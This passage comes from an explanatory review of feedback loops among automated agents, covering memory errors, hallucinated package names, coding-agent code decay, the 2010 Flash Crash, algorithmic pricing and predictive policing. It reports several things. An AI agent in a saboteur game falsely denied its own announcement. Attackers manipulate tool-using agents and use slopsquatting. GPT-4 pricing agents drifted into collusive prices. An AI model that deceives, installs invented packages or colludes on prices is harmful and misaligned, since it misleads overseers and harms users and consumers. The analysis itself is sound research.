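Agents also don't always trust an accurate record. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was the secret saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but some agents could not find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group doubted its own correct records because one agent had confidently contradicted them.

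Kozobarich also recounts a scenario from *Agents of Chaos*, a study that exposed tool-using agents to suspicious messages and requests from outsiders. Two agents rightly refused an attempt to manipulate them, but both relied on the same sign of who was writing, which the attacker might have controlled, and they treated their agreement as an independent check. Agents can easily make the same error with a memory store, where five records that all go back to one guess look like five confirmations. Deleting the original guess would leave the other four records in place.

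This field evidence is thin. The *Agents of Chaos* scenario involved two agents, who reached the right decision. The Village has at most 27 agents, and each of these incidents happened once, in a project not designed as a controlled experiment. Nobody ran the same agents without memory files for comparison. The cases show that a false record can survive a direct correction, but not how often this happens.

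### When memory helps

Without memory, an agent repeats both its work and its mistakes, and most of what it needs to remember is probably true. In Khushiyant's grid simulation, agents with a memory did far better than those without, and markers did not make up for the lack of one. Markers gave agents with a memory a small gain, but scores varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance. The simulation gives stronger evidence that markers are useless to agents that cannot interpret them than that they help agents that can.

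Those agents also forgot by design. The memory of meeting another agent lost half its strength in about 14 steps, and the memory of food in about 46. The memory of a danger would have taken nearly 350 steps, far longer than the 100-step runs. Entries that became too weak disappeared. Agents with room for ten memories did as well as agents with room for fifty, so forgetting didn't hurt their performance, at least on a small grid. However, these agents followed fixed rules and remembered places, so their memories could go out of date, but summarising couldn't turn a guess into a fact.

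A shared record seems to help language-model agents when later agents work with it. Kozobarich cites a study called TerraLingua, in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artefacts for one another. Information became more stable when agents read, changed and combined these artefacts, but leaving more of them without reading them achieved little. The Village agents wrote guides for newcomers but did not point newcomers to them, and learned the same lessons again.

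The feedback loop that entrenches false records can also entrench true ones. In the 39 runs that Chen and colleagues saw recover, the model turned a memory store that was nine-tenths false into one that was mostly true, without outside help. Because the model had no way to identify the right figure, these recoveries probably owed more to luck than to judgment. Adding records that someone has checked is a more dependable way to steer the loop toward the truth.

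The researchers tried this by ensuring that 15 of the 150 new records were true and varying only when these checked records arrived. Falsehoods took over in 47 per cent of this smaller set of runs when there were no checked records, 40 per cent when they came last, 33 per cent when they came at regular intervals, and 20 per cent when they came first. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same when the researchers repeated the test with 220 runs for each schedule.

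A filter that admitted only answers in line with the majority kept corrections out of memory stores that began mostly false, and the false share rose to 99.3 per cent with every model. Labels showing where a record came from made no difference unless they also indicated whether it was true.

Tripling the number of checked records to 45 cut the share of runs in which falsehoods took over to 7 per cent when the checked records came first. When all 45 came at the end, falsehoods took over in 47 per cent of runs, the same share as with no checked records.

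## Code and package names that later coding agents inherit

A coding agent with no memory file still inherits from earlier runs because it reads the program it is about to change. It starts from whatever earlier agents wrote there, including package names, the code's structure, and any security holes.

### Package names that models invent

A software package is a bundle of ready-made code that other programs can use. Most packages come from a public registry, a central server where anyone can download packages and usually upload their own. The main registries are PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package that is in neither registry.

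In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 write 576,000 code samples, then checked the packages they named against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7 per cent referred to packages that did not exist, and these mentions used 205,474 different names. OpenAI's commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, and the open-source models invented 21.7 per cent.

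The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43 per cent of the prompts and in none of them for 39 per cent.

When a model repeatedly invents the same package name, an attacker can predict it. The attacker can ask the model ordinary programming questions, note which packages it invents, and register one of those names with malicious code inside. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. The victim only has to install the package. Similarly, installing a changed release of Cline put an extra program on users' machines. A name that the model doesn't repeat does little damage, because the installation fails and the developer or agent looks for another package.

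Registering the package name also removes the damping feedback, because attempts to install the package no longer end in an error that exposes the mistake. The installation works, and an agent that checks whether the package exists will find that it does.

Newer models still invent package names, though the worst rates have fallen. Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered just one of them could reach users of four companies' models.

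Churilov also found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1 per cent, in about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, but he did not inspect most of them, and some may belong to researchers who registered them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

His list of shared names had been accidentally public for those six months, so he could test whether publishing such names leads people to register them. Someone registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent of each, so he saw no effect. With only 104 shared names, though, he could have detected only a rise to about 10 per cent or more.

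Churilov works alone and has corrected his own figures, which were about a quarter higher when he mistakenly counted some correct code as errors. His models also had to answer in a single reply without looking anything up, whereas a coding agent can search the registry before it installs a package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives an idea of how much looking things up helps. Across eight models, some of them very small, supplying retrieved information cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent. Retraining can reduce the rate by more. Spracklen and colleagues used it to bring one model down from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the share of standard programming problems that model solved fell from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent.

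### One invented name in 237 repositories

On 17 October 2025, one change to a public GitHub repository added 47 "skills", which are text files with instructions for AI agents on how to do particular jobs. A language model had written them, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

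The security researcher Charlie Eriksen found the name while searching GitHub for commands that pointed to missing packages. He reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that it was in 237 repositories by 14 January 2026, when he registered it himself. He traced all of them to the October change. About 100 were forks (copies of the whole original repository) that still had the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

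Forking copies every file in a repository at once, so many of the people who spread the package name had probably never seen it. The count of 237 therefore doesn't represent 237 decisions to use the package. Nearly all the copies came directly from the original, and few were copied again.

Eriksen's package was empty. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automated scanners, he thinks, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. Downloads of unused packages normally fall to zero after the first day, so he attributes the later ones to agents following the skills. That seems the most likely explanation, but download counts don't record whether an agent or a person ran the command.

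Eriksen reports no compromised machines and found no major projects among the 237. His registration of the package name prevents attackers from claiming it, but the wrong instruction remains in every copy that its owner has not corrected.

In the case Eriksen describes, a model wrote a package name, people copied it, and agents probably tried to install it. This chain runs one way, and would become a feedback loop if agents that had read the name wrote it into new skills or programs. Eriksen reports no case of this, so his phrase "agents teaching agents" goes further than his evidence.

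Wrong package names also come from sources other than language models. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes registering 128 unclaimed names that appeared in documentation or scripts. They received 121,539 downloads in seven months. Three names accounted for 79 per cent of the downloads, and all three belong to real tools published under slightly different names. One of the three was downloaded 3,994 times in a week, while react-codeshift was downloaded 12 times in the five days after its first download.

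### Agents that extend their own programs

An agent that extends a program inherits all its earlier design decisions. These are harder to check than an inherited invented name, which is a single wrong word, because the program may work well.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight rounds. In each round, the agent gets a description of new features and the code from the round before. It doesn't get its earlier reasoning, so the code is all it has from previous rounds. It never sees the tests used to check whether the program is correct.

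In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first round requires support only for Python. The second adds two more languages, the third adds searches based on the code's structure, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool in the first round has to rework those parts in the second and fifth. Keeping language-specific code in separate components would let it add a language by adding a component. Both designs pass the first round's tests, so the agent has no feedback at that point on which will be harder to extend.

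The researchers measured how far the code had deteriorated in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) Each function gets a weight:

weight = C × √L

C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which rises with every "if" and loop. L is its number of lines. Erosion is the total weight of functions with C above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions.

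Suppose a program has one large function with C = 20, 100 lines and a weight of 200, and ten small functions, each with C = 4, 25 lines and a weight of 20. An agent can add a feature by expanding the large function to C = 30 and 144 lines, or by writing three more small functions.

| Program | Weight of large function | Weight of small functions | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 200 | 50% |
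| Feature added to the large function | 360 | 200 | 64% |
| Feature added as three small functions | 200 | 260 | 43% |

Agents often added new branches to existing code instead of reorganizing it. On a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a main function of 38 lines and 13 paths. After eight rounds, the function had 240 lines and 92 paths. The program accepted seven settings, each of which users could type in two forms. The agent wrote a separate branch for each form of each setting, although one shared function could have handled them all.

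Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code. No agent completed every round of any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier rounds, in 14.8 per cent of rounds. On average, the last round cost 2.2 times as much as the first.

These results come from models released in late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Newer models did not always write tidier code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

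When agents were told to avoid bloated code, their initial code was cleaner. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. In most cases the code still got worse from round to round. Of the three models tested this way, only GPT-5.4 improved its code between the first round and the last.

### Does messy code make the next change dearer?

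The code-search example makes it plausible that poor design caused the rising costs, but the measurements are only weak evidence for this. A program's erosion had a correlation of 0.17 with the cost of the next round, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while its number of lines had a correlation of 0.50. Erosion had almost no relationship with whether the next round passed its tests. Most of the extra cost may therefore come from programs getting longer, which they would do under any design, or from later rounds requiring harder features.

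A researcher could separate these explanations by stopping after the fourth round, giving half the agents a clean version of the program with the same features, and comparing the cost of the fifth round between the two groups. Orlanski and colleagues left each agent with its own code because they wanted to see problems build up.

On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of agent runs, compared with 53 per cent of the human projects. It also grew five times faster per step in the agents' code, but each of those steps added a whole set of new features, whereas a step in a human project's history may be a small repair.

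### How existing code changes new code

A program can get messier each round without a feedback loop, because an agent that writes equally poor code whatever it finds will still add more of it each time. To test for a loop, a researcher has to change the existing code and see whether the agent then writes differently.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents write less secure code when a project already contains similar insecure code. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5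 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the effect.

In a second experiment with three of the models, agents wrote 96 new web applications in a folder that held unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points, while secure neighbours raised it. Security holes of a kind that could not occur in the new application made little difference, which suggests that agents copy particular solutions rather than simply becoming careless around insecure code.

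The agents' explanations fit this. When asked why they had written a piece of insecure code the way they did, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5 per cent of the time. Such explanations can be wrong, so the comparison between the two versions of each task is better evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested one step, but in a real project the new code becomes an example for the next agent. Suppose agents write insecure code 20 per cent of the time when all similar code is secure and 55 per cent of the time when none of it is, a gap close to the one in the C and C++ tasks. Suppose also that the rate rises in a straight line between these points and that nobody repairs anything. The insecure share s then settles where new code is exactly as insecure as the old:

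s = 0.20 + 0.35 × s, so s = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

Copying raises the long-run share of insecure code from 20 to about 31 per cent. The share does not reach 100 per cent because agents surrounded by bad examples still write secure code 45 per cent of the time. In Chen and colleagues' memory experiment, by contrast, models that retrieved only false figures always repeated them, and many stores ended up almost wholly false. The straight line and the 20 per cent are assumptions. If agents responded more sharply once bad examples passed some threshold, a project could also get stuck with mostly insecure code.

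### Tests, reviews and repairs

Real projects have sources of damping feedback that SlopCodeBench leaves out. Developers usually run tests after every change and undo or fix whatever breaks them. Reviewers read changes before accepting them, and maintainers reorganise code that has become hard to work with.

Tests and human reviewers catch different problems. A test run exposes a package that does not exist, because the program will not install, but a malicious package under the same name may pass. The 240-line function in forge could also pass every test, because tests check what a program does rather than how it is written. A reviewer can object to the function, but only after reading it, and agents can produce code much faster than people can read it.

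Agents can do some of the reviewing. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own insecure code, they found the flaw 69.9 per cent of the time. If a project repaired 70 per cent of new insecure code before accepting it, the long-run share in the example above would fall from 31 to about 7 per cent. The agents reviewed only insecure code, so the test did not measure how often they would wrongly flag secure code.

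The largest set of field data, from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 302,600 changes that AI coding assistants made, alone or with a developer, in 6,299 GitHub repositories. Automatic checkers compared each file before and after the change and found 484,366 new problems. About 89 per cent were "code smells", signs of poor style or structure that do not stop a program from working. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5 and 14.8 per cent of changes introduced at least one problem.

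The researchers found that 22.7 per cent of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the code. Assistants sometimes helped with the repairs. In the hysteria2 project, GitHub Copilot wrote a command that could have let an attacker run their own programs, and a developer later removed it with Copilot's help. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot used a value it had never defined, and the error remained for three weeks until a maintainer fixed it.

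So more than three-quarters of the problems disappeared, which substantially damps the feedback loop. But a problem also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason, and the newest problems had little time to disappear. The survival rate also doesn't measure whether repairs keep pace with new problems. If assistants write twice as much code and the same share of problems survives, twice as many problems pile up. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 68 per cent of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents every day at work.

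Evidence on whole projects is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up only for a while, but the code stayed more complex. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of their human projects before and after January 2024, around when AI assistance became common. Erosion had risen in 59 per cent of them, but the typical increase was only 0.014, about half of what agents in the benchmark added in a single round. Ordinary maintenance may have held erosion down, or many of the projects may have made little use of agents. The researchers did not record which projects used them.

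## Trading and pricing programs that react to one another

Trading programs respond to each other's orders within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Feedback between trading programs contributed to this Flash Crash, though researchers still disagree about what set it off. Pricing programs can also form a feedback loop, in which prices settle at a high level and return there after a disturbance.

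### A seller that followed volume

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the standard account of the 2010 flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch reprinted an edited version of the summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled the market all day, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market, known as buy-side depth, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. This depth determines how much a seller can sell before the price drops.

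At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group, widely identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts as protection against further losses on shares it owned. The group set the program to target a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the group had combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

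Tying sales to trading volume usually makes sense because a busy market can normally absorb more. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, which can happen without their reaching anyone who wants to keep them.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Over those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total. Each resale added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed what the program had already sold.

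### Three minutes of the volume loop

A simple calculation shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose 40,000 contracts trade in the minute before the program starts, and that other trading stays at that level. Suppose also that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then:

contracts sold this minute = 0.09 × last minute's volume

this minute's volume = 40,000 + k × contracts sold this minute

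| Minute | Contracts sold (k = 5) | Volume (k = 5) | Contracts sold (k = 12) | Volume (k = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40,000 | – | 40,000 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 58,000 | 3,600 | 83,200 |
| 2 | 5,220 | 66,100 | 7,488 | 129,856 |
| 3 | 5,949 | 69,745 | 11,687 | 180,244 |

The loop gain is 0.09 × k, where k is the number of times each contract changes hands. If contracts change hands five times, the gain is 0.45, and the program's pace levels off at about 6,500 contracts a minute, compared with just below 4,000 without any resales. The gain reaches 1 at about 11 trades per contract. Above that, as with twelve trades and a gain of 1.08, both sales and volume keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

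The table illustrates the mechanism rather than reconstructing the day's trading, because the regulators' summary gives no value for k and other trading did not stay constant. The real program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or about 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, or roughly 7,000 a minute.

### Fourteen seconds of trading and a five-second pause

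Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but increased their holdings by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Volume was high even though the waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price dropped 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

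By then, a second feedback loop was driving the price down. As the price fell, traders became unwilling or unable to buy, so each further sale lowered it more. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard pauses trading when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6 per cent at the time. Some traders leave these orders, which turn into sales if the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then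 set a new starting price.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, reports that the market reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points, nearly 4 per cent, in the next three minutes.

The pause probably worked by interrupting the price loop rather than the volume loop. At a steady trading pace, a five-second pause would reduce a minute's volume by only about a twelfth, and the fund's program sold faster after the pause than before it. The program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising, because buyers had returned.

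Pauses elsewhere made matters worse. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move so that staff could check whether something was wrong. When only one firm stops, its buy orders disappear while others can keep selling. After 2:45, as the E-mini recovered, some individual shares had almost no buyers left. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

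The one-cent trades were executed against stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that firms posted far from the market price because they had a duty to keep quoting. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the close. In June the SEC approved a rule that pauses trading across all US markets for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moves 10 per cent within five minutes. Unlike a firm's private pause, this stops buyers and sellers together.

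### Was the large sale to blame?

The day after the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) objected to the focus on the fund's sale. It argued that the sale was an ordinary hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's 5.7 million contracts. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales.

The 1.3 per cent figure is weak evidence because it is based on volume, which the program also mistakenly used to measure what the market could absorb. Net buying and selling are more informative. From 2:32 to 2:45, longer-term sellers had net sales of over 80,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers had net purchases of only about 50,000. The fund sold 35,000 contracts, more than the gap of about 30,000. That does not prove the gap would have closed without the fund, since some buyers may have come in only because the price had fallen.

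The share of less than 5 per cent is a better objection, because it means that others did most of the selling when prices fell fastest, though the program could still have started the fall. The share may be low partly because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 per cent of the old volume is only 4.5 per cent of the new.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They studied every E-mini trade during market hours on 6 May and the three previous days, across more than 15,000 accounts, and classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Including slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, the total never exceeded 6,000, a small fraction of what the fund was selling.

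Kirilenko and colleagues found that the second-by-second relationship between price changes and the 16 high-frequency traders' holdings did not change significantly as prices fell, but the same relationship for market makers did. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of the purchases that filled waiting sell orders. Their share was 58 per cent just before the price rose, so they often bought the last contracts at the old price and left slower traders to pay the new one. They traded much the same way on 6 May.

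The same behaviour can therefore be unremarkable in a calm market and harmful in a thin one. A regulator who had tested these programs on the three previous days would have seen the pattern but not the crash. The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show how traders changed or withdrew orders, and Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to establish causes. In a 2014 version of the paper, they went further and wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

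The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this research, so it is not an independent check on their work. Aldrich and colleagues used their own millisecond-level data, which included unexecuted orders. They also found the evidence consistent with a large, badly executed sale in an already unsettled market.

### Broken links and late data

Bart Yueshen and Albert Menkveld put more weight on the connections between markets. Arbitrage normally lets someone selling E-minis reach buyers in other markets. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that these connections failed just before the crash and that the fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after they failed. At the worst point, sellers were asking over 1 per cent less for the E-mini than buyers were offering for SPY. He and Menkveld estimate that this cost the fund between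 $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

According to the regulators, arbitrage spread the fall to the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that a lack of arbitrage deepened the fall in the E-mini, though they call the evidence only "suggestive" in their abstract. Both accounts could be right about different moments.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that public reports of SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash started, and that the delay eventually reached 90 seconds. At that point the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell which prices were current, then returned once the labels made this clear. Alternatively, the rush of trading may simply have delayed the reports.

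If the labels brought buyers back, the five-second pause explains less of the recovery. But the pause may have made the labelling possible. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary, and the regulators did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash. Timing alone cannot separate the effects of the pause and the labels, because there was only one crash and they came so close together.

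### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders to mislead other traders and intending to cancel them before they are filled. According to its complaint, his program placed four to six very large sell orders at once and moved them with the market to keep them at least three or four price steps above the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them.

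These orders put false information into the market by making it look as if many people wanted to sell. According to the complaint, the program ran for more than two hours before the sharp drop and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders so far from the best price affect later prices, and found little or no effect. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. They cannot rule out that some programs watched for such orders and, by reacting to them, drove slower traders out of the market. Nobody outside the trading firms knows what rules their programs followed. In UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market ‘flash crash’* (2016), Eric Aldrich said the spoofing allegations were "100 percent correct", but he and his colleagues conclude in their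 paper that the crash could have happened without Sarao.

In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he also admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. The resulting order found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, the CFTC later reported. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had spent four months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

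Sarao's admissions establish that he manipulated the market that day, but it is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty and settled, so no trial tested the evidence on that question. The fund's sale into a thin market remains the better-supported trigger, though Aldrich and colleagues warn that in a market this close to breaking down, any of millions of actions might have started the slide.

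### Learning programs that settle on high prices

The two booksellers' programs on Amazon each set a price by multiplying the other's price by a fixed factor, whether or not anyone bought the book. Other pricing programs learn from their profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete in a simulated market.

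In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time, and simulated customers bought from one of them or from neither. Each product cost 1 to supply. If each seller set the most profitable price given the other's current price, both would end up charging about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The programs received the previous period's prices but could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

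They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. After every period, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × best Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation (both sellers' last prices), p is the price the program chose, and π is the profit it made. The term best Q(s′) is the highest value in the table for the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the entry, and δ (0.95) sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often as time passes.

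The researchers placed average profits on a scale from 0 per cent (the competitive level) to 100 per cent (the monopoly level). Two programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. In a representative version of the experiment, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then returned to roughly their earlier levels over several periods. Undercutting raised a program's profits briefly but then lowered them, so it was usually not worthwhile. The programs had learned to respond to price cuts in a way that brought prices back to a high level, which is a form of damping feedback.

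### How realistic are the experiments?

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Each program has to learn 3,375 values, one for each of 15 prices in each of 15 × 15 possible situations, and these values keep shifting while its rival is also learning. At 500,000 periods, a shop that changed its price once an hour would need 57 years, and one that changed it every minute would need nearly a year. Firms could train the programs in a simulation first, but that training would help only if the real market and rivals behaved similarly.

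The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found much more competitive prices when a program also calculated what it would have earned at the prices it did not choose. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices can come from too little experimentation, because a program that stops exploring early may never find out that a lower price would earn more. Customers pay the high price whatever its cause, but better exploration would help only if the cause is too little experimentation.

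Evidence from real shops is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations that expected higher profits might have been more likely to adopt the software, so the researchers also used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

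In this 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but did not rise at adopters without any. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

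A general rise in costs or demand would not easily produce this pattern, since it should also have affected stations without competitors or with only one adopter. But the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. They also could not see the software's rules, so the higher margins could have come from learning or from rules that firms programmed in from the start.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received recent prices, sales and profits, along with plans and insights it had written earlier. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of trials or any instruction to cooperate.

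The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version told agents to avoid undermining profitability. Another encouraged them to explore and reminded them that undercutting their competitor would usually sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones. The researchers found that the agents' concern about starting price wars, which appeared in their written plans, helped explain the difference. If competitors used similar agents, a shop owner could therefore raise prices across a market by adding an innocent-looking sentence to the instructions.

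These agents still faced a simplified market, with few sellers and stable demand, so the experiment addresses the objection about learning time better than the objection about realism.

More recent theory suggests that high prices don't require retaliation either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, analyses a seller whose program learns to earn about as much over time as the best single price would have. A second seller then chooses the pricing strategy that earns it the most against that program. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller draws its prices at random from a fixed list and never reacts to the first. This happens because the right mix of prices makes a high price the first seller's most profitable reply. A regulator who tested only for retaliation, using a forced price cut like Calvano and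 colleagues', would miss such a case.

### Why one loop ran away and the other settled

The fund's program followed trading volume, which rose as high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves without bringing in lasting buyers. Unlike the Amazon sellers' programs, a learning program responds to its own profit, which falls when it loses sales by charging far more than customers will pay.

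Speed had different effects in the two markets. In the E-mini, resales raised the volume within seconds, and the selling program responded within about a minute, before enough new buyers could arrive. Among shops, responding quickly to a rival's price cut can stabilize prices, because the rival has less time to profit from the cut. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a model that prices can rise above the competitive level just because one seller can respond faster than another, even if neither is trying to collude.

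The fund's program was limited to selling 75,000 contracts, but that was more than twelve times the most that high-frequency traders and market makers ever held between them. A minimum price would have made the program respond to the state of the market. If it had been set to stop selling once the price fell 2 per cent below its starting level, it would have stopped well before the price reached its low, but the fund would have remained exposed to further losses on its shares.

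The learning programs could choose from only 15 prices and, more importantly, customers could refuse to buy. These limits stopped prices from spiralling but left them well above the competitive level. A trading pause would not lower prices, because both programs would resume with the same tables of expected profits.

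## Systems trained on records their own outputs produced

The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned from the profits their own prices had earned. Software that plans police patrols can form a similar loop, because those patrols produce many of the crime records it later learns from. Even if every record is accurate, the records together can misrepresent where crime happens.

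*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop, concentrating on programs such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police then used to decide where to send officers. PredPol models crimes rather like earthquakes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same area. It learns only from past incidents, some reported by residents and others discovered by officers on patrol. Residents can report a burglary in a district that has no patrols, but officers discover crime only where they go.

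### Drawing balls from an urn

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, and one patrol. Each day, software sends the patrol to one district, chosen with probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. Any crime the patrol finds is added to the record, and no one else reports crimes.

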